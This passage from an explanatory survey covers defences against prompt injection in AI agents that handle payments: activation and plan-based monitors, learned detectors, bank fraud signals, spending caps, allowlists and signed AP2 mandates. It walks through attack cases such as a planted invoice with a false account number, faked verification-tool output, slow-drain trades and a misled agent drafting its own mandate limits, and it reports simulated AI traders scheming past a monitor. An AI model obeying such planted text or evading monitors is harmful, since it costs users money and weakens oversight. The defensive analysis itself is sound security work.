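AgentDrift consists of artificial runs. About a quarter of its "other runs" in this test contained innocent material that resembled an attack, which makes them harder than AgentDojo's clean runs. The detection rate hardly changed between tests, but the false-alarm rate ranged from under 4% to over 31%. The newer model raised fewer false alarms on AgentDojo but more on AgentDrift, so a company can't assume that a better model will solve the problem. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, which may make those results look better than they would elsewhere. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that in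 all four cases, most warnings would be false if attackers hijacked one run in fifty.

Wang and colleagues' AgentWatcher also examines the text that led to an action. It uses a model's attention weights to find the few passages that most influenced the agent's choice. A second model then compares those passages with written rules for what counts as an injection. In one example, an agent had to look up and pay an electricity bill, and AgentWatcher picked out a planted instruction to send money somewhere else first.

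The short extracts help because detectors tend to get worse as the text gets longer. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to 1% or less, while task completion fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2% and task completion stayed at 99%.

Companies can add their own rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the monitor should accept instructions from a source the user names, such as Alice's email when the task is to read it. This rule would prevent many false alarms, but an attacker who had broken into Alice's account could exploit it.

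### Repeating the run without the request

*MELON* (2025) relies on the idea that an agent taken over by planted text should do much the same thing whether or not the user has asked for anything, so it doesn't need a model to judge the agent's intentions.

1. The agent carries out the user's task and chooses its next tool call.
2. In a separate run, the system replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools, but includes everything the tools have returned so far.
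3. The system saves any tool calls that the agent makes in this masked run.
4. If a call in the original run closely resembles a saved one, the system raises an alarm.

Cₜ is the set of calls the agent proposes in the original run, and H is the set of calls saved from the masked run. The detector raises an alarm if sim(c, h) > θ for some c in Cₜ and some h in H, where sim measures similarity and θ is the threshold.

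This method ignores planted text that the agent disregards, because such text produces no tool call in the masked run. It saves the earlier calls because the agent may follow the planted instruction at different points in the two runs. Its disadvantages are that it requires a second run and assumes that honest content never prompts an action by itself.

### A plan to compare against

In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model uses only the user's request to list the fewest tool calls that would complete the task, with a checklist of the values each call should contain. It does this before the agent reads any outside content. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out a booking from London to New York, although both bookings use the same tool.

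The plan will sometimes be wrong, so DRIFT allows the agent to depart from it. An unplanned step that only reads information can go ahead. If an unplanned step would change data or contact someone else, a validating model checks whether it still fits the user's request. If it doesn't, the system asks the user what to do. The tests counted asking the user as a refusal. Another component removes planted instructions from the tools' results before those results enter the agent's memory.

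The table shows what each part added on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Parts in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.6% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| Plan, checklist and permitted departures | 5.4% | 58.5% |
| All parts, including removal of planted instructions | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The permitted departures recovered most of the lost work but more than doubled the number of successful attacks. The final component then reduced that number again. Attacks on banking tasks still succeeded 4.9% of the time, the highest rate among AgentDojo's four areas.

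DRIFT and the other defences did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Two defences that only changed the prompt let more than 35% of attacks through. DRIFT had the best balance between security and completing tasks, but Li and colleagues still conclude that these defences are far from what people would need in practice.

### Learning from examples of hijacked runs

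A detector can also learn what a hijack looks like if someone supplies enough labelled examples. Few real ones exist, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, had a language model generate 12,536 runs in five areas, including email and banking. Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels:

- B (benign) means the step serves the user's task.
- I (injection point) means the agent reads a planted instruction that it will later obey.
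- H (hijacked) means the action serves the attacker's goal.
- F (failed injection) means the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it.

The labels can only occur in certain orders. A plus sign means one or more steps of that kind.

| Kind of run | Order of labels |
|---|---|
| Normal | B⁺ |
| Full hijack | B⁺, I, H⁺ |
| Partial hijack, after which the agent recovers | B⁺, I, one or two H, B⁺ |
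| Delayed hijack | B⁺, I, B⁺, H, B⁺ |
| Resisted attack | B⁺, F, B⁺ |

The normal runs include 1,500 "hard negatives", which contain suspicious-looking but innocent material, such as a genuine security warning. A crude classifier that looked for features such as suspicious words and outside addresses caught 88% of full hijacks. It caught only 8% of partial hijacks and 23% of delayed ones, in which normal work surrounds one or two bad steps.

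DriftNet, the detector Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained on this data, does much better. It converts each step into numbers and adds four features about whether the agent has used email or web addresses outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network processes the sequence and classifies both the whole run and each step. In one banking example, an agent looks up the fees on a loan, and the result contains a false rule that names an outside email address. The four features stay at zero because the agent has only read the address. They change at the next step, when the agent adds the address's owner as a beneficiary.

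Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs whose tasks were not in its training data. It flagged 98.5% of the hijacked runs and 1.5% of the others, including none of the 218 resisted attacks. In 98.7% of hijacked runs, it found the exact step where the attack entered. Its detection rate in banking was slightly lower, at 95.5%. Most of the twelve hijacks it missed were delayed.

These rates are hard to interpret because the runs are artificial. Each one takes place in a small invented world of people and companies, and the same worlds recur. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that recognising the world was enough to classify 86.9% of test runs correctly. The text DriftNet processes includes the names, although its four features don't depend on them. Recognising the world can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a run, so that result is more convincing.

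Abbasi and colleagues provide stronger evidence that such detectors depend on their training data. DriftNet's code was not public, so they rebuilt its design and trained the copy on AgentDrift. The copy's AUROC was 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. Four other detectors trained the same way scored at most 0.52 on AgentDojo. One of these only counted words, yet it scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. It had learned, for example, that "2026" appeared in about three quarters of the benign runs but fewer than one in twenty attacked ones.

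Unfamiliar tools can also make a trained detector raise more false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that reads the order of tool calls, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A version trained with some names hidden stayed at about 7% or below. Detectors trained on part of AgentDojo did well on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUROC as high as 0.996, so a company might get good results by training on its own agents' logs, provided they include enough hijacked runs.

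### Actions that exceed the agent's purpose

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft want monitors to consider what the agent is for as well as what the user has asked. In November 2026 they introduced the Intent Profile, a structured summary of an agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. A language model compiles it from company policies, a description of the agent's role and the developer's settings. If these conflict, company policy takes precedence, followed by the role description and then the developer's settings. The user's request is not part of the profile and cannot change it.

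Let P be the profile, aₜ the action at step t, and hₜ the context at that step. C(aₜ, hₜ, P) equals 1 if the action is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. Copty and colleagues define intent drift as a run in which C equals 0 for at least one step. A malicious request does not count as drift if the agent refuses it.

Suppose an employee asks a company's travel assistant to buy office chairs with the travel card. No attacker is involved and the purchase matches the request, so a monitor like AlignmentCheck should find nothing wrong. But the purchase would violate a profile that covers only travel.

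The team tested this on 887 artificial requests to 35 agents. A language model classified each request as legitimate, out of scope, a deliberate misuse of the agent, or an attack. Its average F1 score was 45% with the policies and settings in their original form, and 79% with the profile. Most of the improvement came from out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%.

Copty and colleagues also compared the profile with AlignmentCheck on 10,536 AgentDojo runs. The profile had a higher AUROC (0.949 against 0.909) and caught 93.3% of successful attacks, against 91.2% for AlignmentCheck. But judging by the published precision figures, at the threshold they used, the profile also flagged about 9% of the runs without a successful attack, while AlignmentCheck flagged about 1%. That is a small gain in detection for so many extra alarms, although a different threshold could give the profile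 a better balance. Nearly all the runs without a successful attack contained a failed one. Only 97 had no attack at all, too few to show how often either monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

The profile suits an agent with a narrow job, such as paying a company's suppliers. A personal assistant like Ana's is meant to do almost any errand, so a description of its purpose would rule out very little. But the profiles in the AgentDojo test also limited where the values in an action could come from, which would be useful for her payment.

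### Drift without an attacker, and users who change their minds

Agents can drift from their task without any planted text. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that takes a vague part of its task too far. Copty and colleagues cite research in which agents kept to their goals less well over long runs and one agent picked up drift from another's log. Ana's assistant might find an old reminder from the plumber and pay that bill too, though she settled it in cash months ago.

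El Hamraoui and colleagues' definition of drift covers both mistakes and attacks. A task usually has several acceptable runs, because the order of some steps doesn't matter. Drift begins at step d if the run matches an acceptable one up to that point and no acceptable run fits what the agent does from d onwards. Opening the bank's website before the email would therefore still be acceptable, while paying the old bill would count as drift.

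AlignmentCheck and DRIFT could catch the second payment because it goes beyond Ana's request. TaskTracker and AgentWatcher look for an instruction in the outside text, so they might not flag a genuine old reminder. The cause also affects what to do next. The assistant can often try again after a mistake, but after an injection the planted email is still in the inbox and could mislead it a second time.

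Users also change their minds. Halfway through the errand, Ana might tell the assistant to pay only €120 today. The log would then show a payment that doesn't match her first request, as it might after an attack. The detector can tell the two apart by the source of the instruction, not the amount, because Ana typed hers in her own conversation with the assistant. It should then replace u with her new request and judge later steps against that. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest something similar for TaskTracker, handling each turn of a conversation separately.

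Detecting a change of intent is harder if Ana sends instructions by email. An attacker can write an email that appears to come from her, so the assistant shouldn't treat an emailed instruction as a change of mind unless something else confirms that she sent it. Without that rule, the attacker's email could fool the detector as well as the assistant.

### What the detectors would make of Ana's invoice

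The table applies each method's design to Ana's two payments. These are predictions, not test results.

| Method | Variant A: €900 to a stranger | Variant B: €240 to a false account number |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activations | Alarm likely, because the email contains an instruction | Alarm unlikely, because the notice is a statement |
| Second model checks each action | Alarm likely, because the payment doesn't match the request | No mismatch with "pay the plumber €240" |
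| Repeat without the request | Alarm likely if the planted instruction works by itself | No alarm from the notice alone |
| Plan and checklist | Wrong payee and wrong amount | Right tool, name and amount |
| Learned from labelled runs | Alarm possible if the detector suits this agent | Depends on whether it can recognise an unfamiliar account |

Most of these methods should notice variant A, but variant B looks like the errand Ana asked for. DRIFT's checklist could stop an attacker from changing the €240, because that amount was in her request. Her request didn't include the account number, so the checklist could only require it to come from the plumber's email, which is where the false number comes from.

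The masked run could also make MELON flag legitimate payments. Even an honest invoice asks for money, so the agent might try to pay it without a request from Ana. If MELON flagged every invoice, its alarms wouldn't help her tell a false account number from a real one.

DriftNet caught 98.7% of attacks tagged "parameter manipulation", the closest category to an altered detail, and this appears to contradict the predictions for variant B. However, Pinjari and Saint-Germain caution that the attack goals partly merged when the model generated the data, and they don't vouch for the tags. AgentDrift's attacks also begin with a planted instruction by definition, whereas variant B needs only a false statement.

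To catch variant B, a monitor has to check where the account number came from or compare it with earlier payments. AgentWatcher could probably trace the number to the false notice, but its rules would also have to treat a change of bank details as suspicious. DriftNet's list of known contacts could include account numbers, and an Intent Profile could require account numbers to come from Ana's saved payees. But none of these detectors could confirm the account number on a first payment, and neither could SA-CUA's check.

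### Fraud detection at banks and card networks

Banks and card networks checked payments for unusual behaviour long before AI agents existed. When a customer submits a payment, the bank's software compares it with the customer's history and known fraud patterns, then gives it a risk score. The bank may delay or block a high-scoring payment, or contact the customer. Only some of the signals it uses still work when an agent makes the payment.

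| Signal | What it can reveal | When software does the clicking |
|---|---|---|
| New payee | Money is going to an account the customer has never paid | Still works |
| Unusual amount | The payment is larger than the customer's normal spending | Still works |
| Receiving account | Other victims have reported it, or it has suddenly received many transfers | Still works |
| Time of day | The customer is normally asleep | Weaker, because an agent can work at any hour |
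| Device and location | Someone has logged in from an unfamiliar phone or country | Misleading, because the agent may use the customer's own browser or a computer in a data centre |
| Typing, pointer movements and pauses | Someone else is at the keyboard, or the customer is hesitating | Mostly lost |

If Ana's assistant runs in her own browser, a hijacked payment comes from her usual device and location, under her genuine login, which would wrongly reassure the bank. If the assistant runs on a remote computer, even her legitimate payments come from an unfamiliar device. Its clicks and keystrokes may also resemble those of the automated programs that thieves use. If the bank blocked all such activity, it would also block legitimate agents, but ignoring it would help thieves. If agents identified themselves, the bank could compare each payment with the same agent's earlier ones.

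Variant A gives the bank two warnings, a large amount and a new payee, while Variant B gives it only the new payee. The assistant's log lists the payment as going to the plumber, but the bank can tell that Ana has never sent money to this account. That warning is weak, because she also pays honest businesses for the first time. The bank has much better evidence if other customers have reported the same account, which neither Ana nor her assistant could have learned from the email. Banks generally keep the detection and false-alarm rates of their fraud systems private, so outsiders can't compare them with the agent monitors.

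Monitors that examine one payment at a time can also miss a fraud spread across many payments. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, simulated a market with ten AI traders. They instructed one to launch a token, attract buyers and plan its own exit, and another to promote the token. In half of the eight runs, an AI monitor could allow, flag or block each financial request, but it didn't have access to most of the traders' messages. In the run the team examined most closely, the monitor repeatedly blocked attempts to sell. The promotion continued, and a later request that the monitor did not block coincided with a change in the holder's token balance.

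The traders had orders to behave badly, so the experiment can't show how common such schemes would be, but it does show why a monitor may need information from more than one agent. A thief who took €20 from each of a thousand people might not trigger an alarm in any single assistant, but a bank could notice the payments arriving in one account.

### What can be undone after an alarm

El Hamraoui and colleagues divide drift according to what the agent did before anyone noticed. If the agent only read things and the cause was a passing error, the system can return it to an earlier step and let it continue. If the cause, such as a planted email, is still there, the system also has to record the problem so that the agent doesn't repeat it. If the agent changed something outside itself, resetting its memory won't reverse the change.

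Their recovery software starts at the step that a separate detector flags as the beginning of the drift and works backwards through the log until it finds several steps in a row that fit the task. As it goes, it lists every change the agent made and checks the tools' documentation for a way to reverse each one. It then either returns the agent to an earlier step or sends a report to a person. The current version always reports to a person if the agent made any change, because the team has left automatic reversal for later. DriftNet's step labels could help that person by showing which email to distrust and which actions to inspect.

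For Ana, the options depend on how far the payment has gone.

| When the alarm comes | What she can do |
|---|---|
| The assistant has filled in the form but not submitted it | Clear the form |
| The assistant has saved a new payee | Delete the payee |
| The transfer is scheduled for later | Cancel it |
| The bank has sent the transfer | Ask the bank to try to recall it |
| The assistant has paid by card | Dispute the charge |
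| The assistant has leaked a password | Change it and end any open sessions |
| The assistant has leaked private messages | Warn the people affected, since she can't take the messages back |

An instant transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds. A recall often fails once the recipient has moved the money, and the receiving bank may need the recipient's consent to return it. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's tests, DriftNet examined completed logs. Used this way, its alarm could come too late to stop a transfer. They say the same design could check a run in progress, but they haven't tested that.

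Variant B leaves even less time, because there may be no alarm. By the time the plumber asks about the unpaid bill, the €240 has probably left the attacker's account, and Ana still owes the plumber for the repair.

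## The case for limits outside the agent

Because stolen money is hard to recover, some researchers and payment companies focus on limiting what an agent can spend. Ana's bank could refuse any payment above €300 that her assistant submits. The bank's software would only have to compare the amount with the limit, and the result would be the same whether the assistant was working normally, had made a mistake or was following an attacker's instructions.

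Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls this approach "bounded autonomy". It aims to widen the range of payments that people can safely hand over to software, rather than to give the software as much freedom as possible. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, assumes that planted text can make an agent propose any transaction, and asks what a wallet can still guarantee.

The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never spend more than €300", is too weak because the model may instead follow planted text in the same context. The limit could instead be set in the bank's payment system, a digital wallet, the merchant's checkout or a gateway, which is software that passes an agent's requests to a payment service.

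A limit also has to cover every route to the money. OpenAI's checkout control for Atlas didn't cover Amazon's assistant, which placed the order in Zenity's demonstration. A cap on the card would have applied to both assistants. Strangers must also be unable to loosen the limit. In the Grok case, the attacker loosened the wallet's limit before taking the tokens.

### Caps, lists, windows and budgets

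| Limit | Example for Ana | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | No single payment above €300 | Make several smaller payments |
| Payee allowlist | Payments only to accounts on a list | Send money to a listed account for no good reason |
| Time window | Payments only until Friday | Steal before Friday |
| Budget | No more than €500 a month in total | Take up to €500 |

Together, the limits set a maximum loss. If a rule allows *n* payments of at most *c* each, with a total budget of *B*, an attacker who fully controls the agent can take no more than the smaller of *n* × *c* and *B* before the budget resets. Four payments a month, capped at €300 each, limit the loss to €1,200, and a monthly budget of €500 lowers that to €500. The detectors in the previous section set no such maximum, because their protection depends on recognising the attack.

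The details of a budget affect how much a customer can lose. According to its documentation, the payment provider Dakota lets a customer set a rule that gives each payee a separate budget. If Ana had four payees with €300 each, adding a fifth would raise her possible loss from €1,200 to €1,500, although nobody had approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if the rule also has an overall ceiling. It treats swapping one payee for another as adding, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

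### A payee list under attack

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested limits of this kind on 4,371 attacks from a public contest. The contest began in March 2026 and had five levels and $6,500 in prizes. Participants tried to persuade a payment agent in a simulated bank to break its policy.

| Level | Who the agent could pay | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 |
| 2 | Three listed recipients | $2,500 |
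| 3 | One listed recipient | $500 |
| 4 | One listed recipient, with an audit code | $1,000 |
| 5 | Nobody | None |

Uchibeke replayed the attacks against 14 models, with and without ordinary software that checked each requested transfer against the level's policy before it went ahead. Without the check, any transfer the model requested went ahead. At Levels 2 to 4, the models alone paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. A payment to a permitted recipient still succeeded in 25,370 of those runs, so the check wasn't simply blocking everything.

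The zero failures are less surprising than they look, because the study counted a failure when money went to a recipient who was not on the list, and the check refused such recipients. The result shows that the software worked and that none of these attacks got around it. The contest's best-known figure is even weaker evidence. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for Level 5 in 879 live attempts, but that level gave the agent no power to pay anyone, so a working check would have refused every request.

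Without the check, about 80% of failures came from a single trick, in which attackers wrote messages that imitated the output of the bank's tool for verifying recipients. The trick worked on seven of the 14 models at least once, apparently because they treated the verification as already done. It did not work on the external check, because that check examined the actual recipient and never read the conversation.

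The attackers in this contest typed directly to the agent, so the contest did not test indirect prompt injection. This matters little for the check, which has no information about where a request came from. The study's bigger limitation is that it included no ordinary errands, so it can't show how often such a check would interfere with them. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, though the released data let others recalculate the results.

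Five models never paid a forbidden recipient even without the check. This is weak evidence that choosing one of them would be enough, because the 140 failures came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. A few more inventive contestants could have changed the ranking. The allowlist has a different weakness. Uchibeke acknowledges that a permitted recipient may not be owed the money. If Ana's assistant paid a plumbing bill that she had already settled in cash, the check would allow the payment.

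### Losses that stay within the rules

A fixed list suits invoices better than it suits trading, where an agent may legitimately deal with many parties and lose a little to fees each time. Ghosh's system, proof-gated signing, is a guard for cryptocurrency wallets that limits loss as well as recipients. It simulates each transaction the agent proposes and calculates two quantities:

L = value leaving the wallet − value coming in − value received by approved payees

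V = value leaving the wallet − value received by approved payees

L is the unexplained loss, and V is the amount at stake apart from approved payments. With the settings in Ghosh's tests, the guard signs only if both of these conditions hold:

L ≤ 3% of V + $25

losses so far in the session + L ≤ $5,000

These are some small examples, with prices held fixed for simplicity:

| Proposed transaction | L | V | Largest L allowed | Result |
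|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $240 to an approved payee | $0 | $0 | $25 | Allowed |
| Pay $240 to a stranger | $240 | $240 | $32.20 | Refused |
| Exchange $1,000 for tokens worth $960 | $40 | $1,000 | $55 | Allowed |
| Exchange $1,000 for tokens worth $900 | $100 | $1,000 | $55 | Refused |

The actual guard also blocks the second payment under a separate rule against sending money to unlisted recipients, and it tests each transaction across a range of possible prices.

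The session budget limits losses to attackers who stay under the per-trade limit. Suppose a dishonest exchange takes 1.8% of every $10,000 trade. Each trade loses $180, well under the $325 allowed. After 27 trades the wallet has lost $4,860, and the guard blocks the next one because it would bring the total to $5,040. The owner has still lost almost the whole budget, and the attacker can start again in a new session.

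Ghosh also worries that a cryptocurrency transaction can change between the check and its execution. An attacker may alter the price or replace the program that the wallet is about to use. The guard therefore attaches conditions to the transaction, such as the minimum that the wallet or payee must receive, and the wallet cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Harmless scenarios completed (of 120) |
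|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and loss rule, without attached conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% |

All nine harmful scenarios that the full system failed to prevent were slow drains. The budget kept the attacker's gain below $4,800 in each. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios and warns against reading 93.6% as a forecast for real attacks.

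A budget can also block harmless transactions, because ordinary trading fees count toward it. In a separate test of 200 random harmless transactions across five sessions, the budget blocked nine, in three of the sessions. A wallet's owner has to choose between a tighter limit on theft and fewer interruptions.

Ghosh also asked a Claude model to review some of the transactions, as a detector would. Showing it the simulation results helped it catch some attacks but made it worse at catching another, in which a trading program behaved properly during the simulation and changed afterward. The model approved two of the five attempts at that attack without the results and all five with them.

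### Carrying a limit from the user to the merchant

A bank's cap works only for payments from that bank. When an agent shops on the open web, the merchant and the card company also need to know what the user has allowed. Card payments have no built-in way to convey this. As tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) explains, they are based on the assumption that whoever presents a card is the cardholder or someone the cardholder gave it to.

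Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to fill the gap with signed payment mandates. Google released the first version in 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Further work is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase has a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

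The steps are simplest when the user is present:

1. The agent fills a shopping cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the record.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model is allowed to control, shows the purchase to the user, who approves it. The signature comes from the user's own credential or from an agent provider that the other companies trust.
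4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate is valid and matches the record it signed, and then takes the payment.

If the user won't be present for the final purchase, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits instead of a finished cart and name the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later signs the final, "closed" mandates with that key. The merchant must then also check the cart against the limits on what the agent may buy, while the payment companies check the limits on the money. They must do this with ordinary code, even if they use a language model elsewhere.

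AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets limits on spending, including allowed payees, an amount range, a date range, a number of repeat payments and a total budget. A user could authorise up to twelve monthly payments to one shop, with a ceiling on the total. The ceiling works only if somebody keeps a record of every earlier payment. The specification also forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several different purchases, but a hijacked agent might do so anyway, so the companies that verify mandates have to detect it.

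AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that a merchant who is unsure what an absent user wants can require the user to return and confirm, and that the card issuer can demand its own check. The documentation lists real-time bank transfers on its roadmap, so AP2 is not yet well suited to Ana's payment. Using it would also ask a lot of her plumber, who emails invoices and would need software that can sign a checkout.

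### The card networks

Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of the card a customer has chosen, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token is a substitute for the card number, and the network can restrict or cancel the token without replacing the card. Mastercard was also looking for places to use this approach. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported the deals with OpenAI and Tencent in early November, and Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) presented Agent Pay for Machines in October.

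Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, is more about identity. An agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so that the merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, November 2026) still grouped the protocol with others for card checkout and agent identity.

Both networks' schemes would help a merchant keep out impostors, but an identity check or a token is not enough against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant is still the genuine assistant, with a genuine token. The protection comes from the limits attached to the identity check and the token. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in payments between businesses is shifting toward whoever decides what the software may do.

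### When the agent drafts its own limits

In AP2, the companies that enforce a mandate are separate from the agent, but the agent writes the mandate's first draft. An attacker who misleads the agent early enough doesn't need to forge a signature. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

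In one, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and then leaves the agent to buy it.

1. A change to the agent's internal instructions has weakened the component that compares draft limits with the user's request.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its pricing tool returns that range and leaves out the payee.
3. The agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who gets paid.
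4. The user sees the higher maximum with the merchant's explanation and no warning, and approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

This attack needs a weakened agent and an inattentive user, which makes it less alarming than a single email that empties an account. The gap is still real, because AP2 protects a mandate after it is signed but lets the agent decide what goes into it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction and reject any maximum above the user's limit. That last check works only if the user's original $50 limit reaches the trusted surface without passing through the agent, since a hijacked agent could change that number too.

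A signature can also grant more than the screen shows. In an example from You et al., someone approves a $25 payment for a coffee subscription, to be made by Friday in a digital currency. The wallet displays the right shop, amount and deadline, but it signs a permit that gives the shop an allowance to spend. Friday is the deadline for submitting the permit, and the allowance itself has no end date. Anyone who steals the shop's key a month later can send the $25 to any address.

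You et al. generated 2,130 signed objects of the kinds used in agent payments and ran programs that tried to misuse them. In 1,680 cases, at least one program made a transfer that the user's mandate forbade. Of these, 265 had passed both a check of the displayed fields and an address allowlist. Simulating the intended payment missed 840, because an attacker can use the same signature to do something else.

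Comparing a payment with the merchant's own request was the least useful check. Where it applied, it accepted 690 of 780 bad objects, but only 120 when the requirements came from the user's mandate instead. The team's checker, Closure, works out every transfer that a signature could permit. It rejected all 1,680 bad objects and accepted the other 450 objects.

The team deliberately built faults into many of the objects, so the figure of 265 doesn't measure how common the problem is. The study also covers only cryptocurrency wallets. Ana's bank transfer doesn't create a reusable allowance, but the general lesson applies to a card stored with a merchant, where one approval can also permit later charges.

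### What the limits would do for Ana

The table assumes that Ana's bank enforces each limit and that her assistant cannot change it.

| Limit | Variant A: €900 to a stranger | Variant B: €240 to a false account number |
|---|---|---|
| €300 cap on each payment | Blocked | Goes through |
| €240 budget for this errand | Blocked | Goes through |
| Payments only this week | Goes through | Goes through |
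| Allowlist of payee names | Blocked | Goes through |
| Allowlist of account numbers | Blocked | Blocked |

An attacker who guessed the €300 cap could replace the €900 payment with three of €300, so Ana would need a budget as well. With a €240 budget, the attacker could still take €240. Caps and budgets can't stop variant B at all, because the amount is the one Ana asked for.

An allowlist of account numbers is the only limit here that stops both variants, and the bank can enforce it without seeing the email. It is essentially the strict policy that CaMeL would need, moved from the agent's software to the bank. It has the same problem with a first payment, because someone has to add the plumber's number to the list. If the assistant can do that, the list offers no protection. If Ana copies the number from the false notice, the attacker's account becomes an approved payee, and future payments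 to it will also go through.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. If the attacker's account is not in the plumber's name, Ana's bank should warn her of a mismatch. But Ana can override the warning, and an assistant acting on the false claim that the plumber has changed banks might do so for her.

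### The case for no payment power

With the lowest possible cap, zero, an assistant could find the invoice, check it against earlier ones and fill in the form, but Ana would have to send the money herself. People who favour this arrangement point out that she would still save most of the time, since the last step takes her perhaps a minute. An attacker could then no longer take money through the assistant alone.

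Official advice has leaned toward limits outside the agent. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection has been, and urged developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. The same month, the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Both came before the large improvements in Anthropic's July 2026 tests, and a blanket ban now looks harder to justify for ordinary browsing. The centre's main point still holds, because a low rate of successful attacks doesn't guarantee safety.

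Companies that sell assistants have often limited what the assistants can do with money. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it blocked the extension from financial-services sites. OpenAI, Google and the largest American banks have set similar limits. These companies would gain from offering more automation, so their caution is fairly good evidence that they consider the risk serious.

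An assistant can do expensive damage without paying anyone, as Zenity showed with password resets and a changed delivery address. An attacker who gains a password doesn't need the assistant to make payments. Blocking payments is therefore incomplete unless the assistant is also blocked from adding payees, changing addresses and completing password resets.

It doesn't solve variant B either. If the assistant fills in the false account number and Ana presses the button, the attacker gets the €240. She has a chance to notice, but a long account number is easy to approve when the rest of the form looks right.

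The other side objects that zero is too strict for routine payments. A monthly payment with a fixed cap, to an account Ana has paid for years, carries little risk of theft, and people already let utilities collect such bills by direct debit. A reasonable arrangement would let the assistant make those payments but require Ana to approve any transfer to a new account. This would be only slightly less convenient, since most people rarely add payees.

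### Who bears the loss

If a payment goes wrong, the records may be split among several companies. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

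AP2's mandates and receipts would connect some of them. Together they can establish which limits the user approved, what the merchant offered and which key signed the purchase. They can't prove that the user understood the limits, or that nobody had misled the agent that drafted them. In the camera example, the records would favour the merchant. Luitel adds that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but it wouldn't require a verifiable chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

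Existing payment law turns mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment, and it was not written for AI agents.

| | Unauthorised payment | Authorised payment to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the second Payment Services Directive | The bank must normally refund it; the customer may bear up to €50, or everything in a case of fraud or gross negligence | The bank is generally not liable if it used the account number it received, but must try to recover the money |
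| US, bank transfers under Regulation E | A customer who reports promptly usually loses no more than $50 | Generally no right to a refund |
| US, credit cards | The customer's liability is at most $50 | The customer may be able to dispute the charge |

In variant A, Ana can argue that she authorised a payment of €240 to a plumber, not €900 to a stranger. Under EU law, a record that someone used her login doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. If the bank failed to require strong authentication when it should have, she normally bears none of the loss. The bank might answer that she was grossly negligent in letting software use her account.

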